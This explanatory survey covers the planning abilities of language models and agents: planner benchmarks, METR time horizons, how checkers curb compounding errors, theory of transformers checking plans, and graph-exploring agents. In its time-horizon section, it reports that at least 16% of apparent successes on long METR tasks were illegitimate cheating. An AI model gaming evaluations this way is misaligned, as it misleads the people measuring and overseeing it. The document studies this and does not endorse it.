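*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) shows how quickly the slogan "LLMs can't plan" went out of date. The slogan goes back to 2022, when language models failed even on small planning problems, and Kambhampati and colleagues used a version of it in the title of a 2024 position paper. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, running an elevator and pushing boxes. PlanBench, a common earlier test, has at most 5 blocks and plans of up to 16 steps. The new tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

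Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked its plan. The classical planners, which are search programs written for such problems, had 30 minutes per task. In a second version of the tasks, random strings replaced all names, so a model couldn't use words like "truck" to guess what an action does. The table shows the number of tasks solved and includes a 2026 Gemini model covered in the current version of the paper.

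| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Memory of similar problems may have helped the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight domains despite the random names. In the other four, it still solved 134 tasks with random names, compared with 141 with normal names, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

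It is less clear how much of this is search. Any valid plan counted, however long. In the block-stacking domain, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which needs hardly any lookahead. The models did best in domains with repetitive action patterns. In the domain about making sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 tasks and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In the planetary rover domain, Gemini solved only 16 and the planner solved 31. R1 solved 157 tasks although it was one of the models that collapsed on DeepRD, which also suggests that many long plans don't need a deep search.

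Classical planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan. They also often need only seconds on one processor core, whereas R1 alone takes up more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### Tasks that take a person a day

The best-known measure of how long agents can work independently comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives agents' 50% time horizons on software tasks, using the same measure as for GPT-6 Astra earlier, again counted in human working time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

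An agent could hardly have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human 27 hours if its mistakes piled up. If it makes one decision for every minute of human work, the task takes 1,620 decisions, and a 50% chance of getting through all of them allows only about one fatal mistake per 2,300 decisions. Either the individual decisions are extremely reliable or the agent repairs most of its errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to improvements in both reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes, helped by better reasoning and tool use.

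METR's time-horizon results refute the conclusion that agents can't carry out long tasks, but they don't show that agents can plan 100 steps ahead. A day of programming can consist of hundreds of small decisions, and a test can confirm or refute each one within minutes.

The 50% figure also says little about reliability. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizons at 80% success for six models released between November 2025 and April 2026 were four to ten times shorter than those at 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6 they were about 70 minutes and 12 hours. This gap is informative. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its chance of finishing a task of length t would be

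2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be only about three times shorter. The real curve is flatter, so agents fail at some short tasks and succeed at some very long ones. Something other than length must account for much of the difficulty. Cheating distorts the long end as well: on tasks of more than eight hours in METR's earlier test set, at least 16% of the apparent successes turned out to be illegitimate.

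Agents do less well on everyday work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines tasks that its researchers delegated to agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80%-success time horizons extrapolated from METR's results are about 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

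Real tasks often have unclear goals, depend on unwritten knowledge and produce results that no program can check, so this gap should not be read as a failure of search. The METR report points to judgment as the weak spot. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Designing a good evaluation has little in common with finding a path through a known graph.

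### How checking changes the arithmetic

The graph experiments did expose one problem that should carry over to agents, the build-up of small errors over many steps. Checking can reduce it dramatically. Let ε be the error rate per step and c the share of errors that a checker catches, and suppose the agent retries a caught step once. A step then fails if the checker misses the error or the retry also goes wrong, so the chance of completing T steps is

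(1 − ε·(1 − c + c·ε))^T

The table uses an error rate of 1%.

| Errors caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |

If a checker catches nine in ten of an agent's errors, the agent can take about nine times as many steps at the same overall success rate. At that point, improving the checker helps more than allowing further retries, which add almost nothing because nearly all the remaining failures are errors the checker missed.

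The calculation makes three generous assumptions. It treats the retry as independent of the first attempt, but a model that overlooked an edge once may well overlook it again. If retries always repeated the original mistake, success would stay at 37%. The calculation also assumes that the checker never rejects a correct step. If it wrongly rejected 10% of them and the agent redid each one without a further check, success over 100 steps would fall from 90% to about 81%. Finally, the calculation assumes that the agent can undo a failed step.

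In software, a compiler or test suite catches many errors independently of the model. In other work, the checker may be another language model, or the agent itself reviewing a plan before it acts, so the quality of the check depends on how well transformers can check plans.

### Which plans a transformer can learn to check

A path through an explicit graph is easy to check because each edge takes one look-up. Checking a plan is harder, since the plan lists only actions and the checker has to work out how they change the state. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines when a transformer that has learned to check short plans will also check longer ones correctly.

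The main tool is C-RASP, a small programming language for describing computations suited to transformers. A C-RASP program can test which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add or subtract such counts, and compare them. Attention that spreads its weight evenly over the text can do this kind of counting at any length. Earlier work proved that if a task has a program in a version of C-RASP that can also refer to nearby positions, an idealized form of training on short inputs eventually yields a transformer that works on longer ones. Experiments suggest that transformers usually fail to generalize to longer inputs on tasks without such a program.

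Take a domain in which actions add a colour to a bag or remove it. Suppose that the agent can add a colour only if it is absent and remove it only if it is present. Additions and removals must then alternate, so

(1 if red was there at the start, otherwise 0) + additions of red − removals of red

is always 1 or 0, and it tells the checker whether red is in the bag. Counting is enough.

Counting fails if the agent can also add red when it is already in the bag, which has no effect. If the bag starts empty, the plan "add red, add red, remove red" leaves it empty, but subtracting removals from additions gives 1. The checker instead has to find the last action that adds or removes red and ignore the earlier ones. Theorists call this the flip-flop problem, and no C-RASP program solves it. Attention has to single out one position, however many similar ones the plan contains.

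Sarrof and colleagues prove results of this kind for four classes of planning domain. STRIPS is the standard formalism for planning problems.

| Class of domain | What its actions can do | Does checking generalize to longer plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-free | Only make facts true | Yes. A fact holds if it held at the start or any action has added it |
| Well-formed | Every listed effect really changes the state | Yes, by counting as with the colours |
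| General STRIPS | Some effects may change nothing | Not in every domain, because some contain the flip-flop problem |
| Conditional effects | The same action has different effects in different states | Not in every domain, because some require telling odd counts from even ones |

Lights Out belongs to the last class. Whether a light is on depends on whether an odd or even number of presses affected it, which is the parity problem that small transformers failed to learn in earlier experiments.

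Longer plans also tend to involve more objects, and C-RASP can't handle names that never occurred in training. The paper therefore introduces C*-RASP, which adds one operation that tests whether tokens in two places name the same objects, whatever the objects are. A program can use it to check that the ball and room in "pick up ball 7 in room 2" match those in the fact "ball 7 is in room 2". Sarrof and colleagues prove that the positive results for delete-free and well-formed domains still hold when the number of objects grows.

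They tested the theory on small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high in all the well-formed and delete-free domains, but it fell as plans grew longer in the version of the colour domain that allows pointless actions. On ordinary Lights Out, the model did no better than guessing. It generalized perfectly when they rewrote the puzzle as a well-formed domain, with a separate action for every combination of on and off states among the lights a press affects. Pressing a corner light affects that light and its two neighbours, so it becomes 2³ = 8 actions.

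The puzzle is the same in both versions, but in the second, the name of each action reveals the state of the lights, so the checker no longer has to reconstruct it from the whole history. An agent gets similar information when its environment reports the current state after each action. This suggests, though the experiments didn't test it, that agents should look up the state of a file or database rather than infer it from a long log of their own actions.

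In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) treat an agent workflow as a machine with a finite number of states, where each action moves the machine from one state to another. They give a procedure that determines, for any such machine, whether C-RASP can recognize its valid sequences. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized very differently on two similar patterns, one built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and the other from "ab" and "aabb".

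The positive results cover a good share of planning problems. In 70% of the domains from the competition's 2023 learning track, the standard generators produce only well-formed problems. However, the theory concerns idealized training and models that answer without a chain of thought. A model that wrote down the state after each action could avoid the flip-flop problem. The theory also covers only checking plans, and finding a plan is in general a much harder computational problem. Sarrof and colleagues note that earlier language models struggled to check even their own plans.

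### Search programs, hybrids and graph agents

An agent that can write and run code can use a program to search a graph instead of reasoning through the search itself. *GTA* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) cites a method in which the model writes a program for each graph problem, which reached 92.7% to 99.9% on five existing benchmarks. *GTA*'s own agent works without code. It picks the best way of presenting the graph, such as a table or a list of sentences, then splits the problem into smaller steps. This raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-4 from 53.5% to 69.1% on easy problems and from 33.0% to 41.5% on hard ones. The benchmarks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but running a program avoids the kind of error that made R1 fail, such as overlooking an edge halfway through.

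In the same study, accuracy on connectivity in sparse graphs ranged from 60.5% to 89.1% depending only on how the graph was formatted. Some failures at graph reasoning are therefore partly failures to interpret the input.

Hybrids divide the work between a language model and a search program. A*, a standard method for finding cheap paths, always expands the vertex v with the lowest value of

g(v) + h(v)

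where g(v) is the cost of the best path found so far from the start to v and h(v) is an estimate of the remaining cost. If h never overestimates, A* finds a cheapest path. On a road map, straight-line distance works well as the estimate. A computer network whose edge weights are delays or prices has no such distance, but a program can compute the costs from a few landmark vertices to all others in advance. If edges run both ways, the difference between the goal's cost and v's cost from the same landmark can never exceed the true cost from v to the goal.

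A language model can use these estimates to suggest waypoints that steer the search towards promising regions. On networks of up to 2,000 vertices, this cut the number of vertices that A* expanded by about half, but the paths it found had slightly higher total edge weight. The program still keeps exact track of the graph and the search, so a bad suggestion wastes time or money but can't produce a path along an edge that doesn't exist.

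When a graph is too big for the prompt, an agent can explore it one vertex at a time with simple navigation tools. *GraphWalk* (2026) reports that agents with such tools solved mazes that language models couldn't solve with the whole maze in the prompt. The tools contained no knowledge about mazes, so the gain came from exploring step by step.

Agents that explore a graph can use up moves collecting evidence they have already seen. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let agents walk through a graph of evidence for and against a made-up scientific claim, with six moves before they had to give a verdict. The simplest graph had one supporting and one opposing observation. They then added four more paths to the same supporting observation, as when a result appears in a table, a summary and a conclusion. The share of moves used on evidence the agent had already seen rose in all four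 models tested, by between 5.8 and 38.8 percentage points. The agents had a list of the vertices they had visited, but they still collected the same observation again under another name.

Training Qwen3-4B against such repeats raised its accuracy on the same test claims from 42.5% to 87.1% and cut its share of repeated moves from 42.0% to 4.2%, but it also reached fewer of the distinct sources, 80.5% instead of 87.7%. When the graph contained five supporting sources and one opposing one, the trained agent stopped after finding about a third of them. On real scientific claims, its accuracy was 3.6 points lower than before training. Here too, ordinary code achieved most of what the training did. A simple program that grouped duplicate paths in advance raised the untrained model's accuracy to 83.3%, with no repeated moves and 95.9% of the sources reached. These were small models, so stronger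 agents may waste fewer moves.

### Where limited lookahead should still matter

None of the agent benchmarks above varies lookahead directly, so what follows is inference from the graph results. Limited lookahead should do the most harm when an agent can't undo a wrong move and the mistake shows up only much later.

In the star with two arms of length 100, for example, an agent that can backtrack always reaches the goal within 300 moves. If the edges are one-way and the agent can't see the end of either arm, it reaches the goal half the time. With three such choices in a row, it succeeds only one time in eight. Making each step more reliable doesn't improve these odds. Checking one step at a time doesn't either, because every move along the wrong arm is legal.

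In software work, an agent can usually undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a file. This may be one reason why agents manage such long programming tasks. But some actions can't be undone, such as sending a message, spending a fixed budget, or deleting a column from a live database. An agent that deletes the column may discover only weeks later that the annual accounts depend on it.

Even then, lookahead matters only if the agent has no other way to spot the mistake in advance. In one planning competition domain, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picking up spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. A worker who leaves a needed spanner behind can't go back for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 of these tasks and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved only 30, presumably because "pick up every spanner you pass" is an easy rule to find. Sokoban has no such simple rule. The player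 can push boxes but never pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban tasks and the planner solved 22. These results fit the inference but support it only weakly, because Gemini fell even further behind on the rover tasks.

Developers can often remove the problem by making moves reversible. An agent can try a change on a copy of the database, or explore the consequences in a simulator if one exists. Where neither is possible, it has to work out the consequences in advance, most likely in written reasoning that a monitor could read, or ask a person before it commits.

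A direct test would let agents explore hidden graphs one move at a time, with lookaheads from 2 into the hundreds. It would run each graph twice, once with two-way edges and once with one-way edges. If the agents could inspect the rules before moving but not run a search program, the difference between the two success rates would show how much they rely on being able to turn back.
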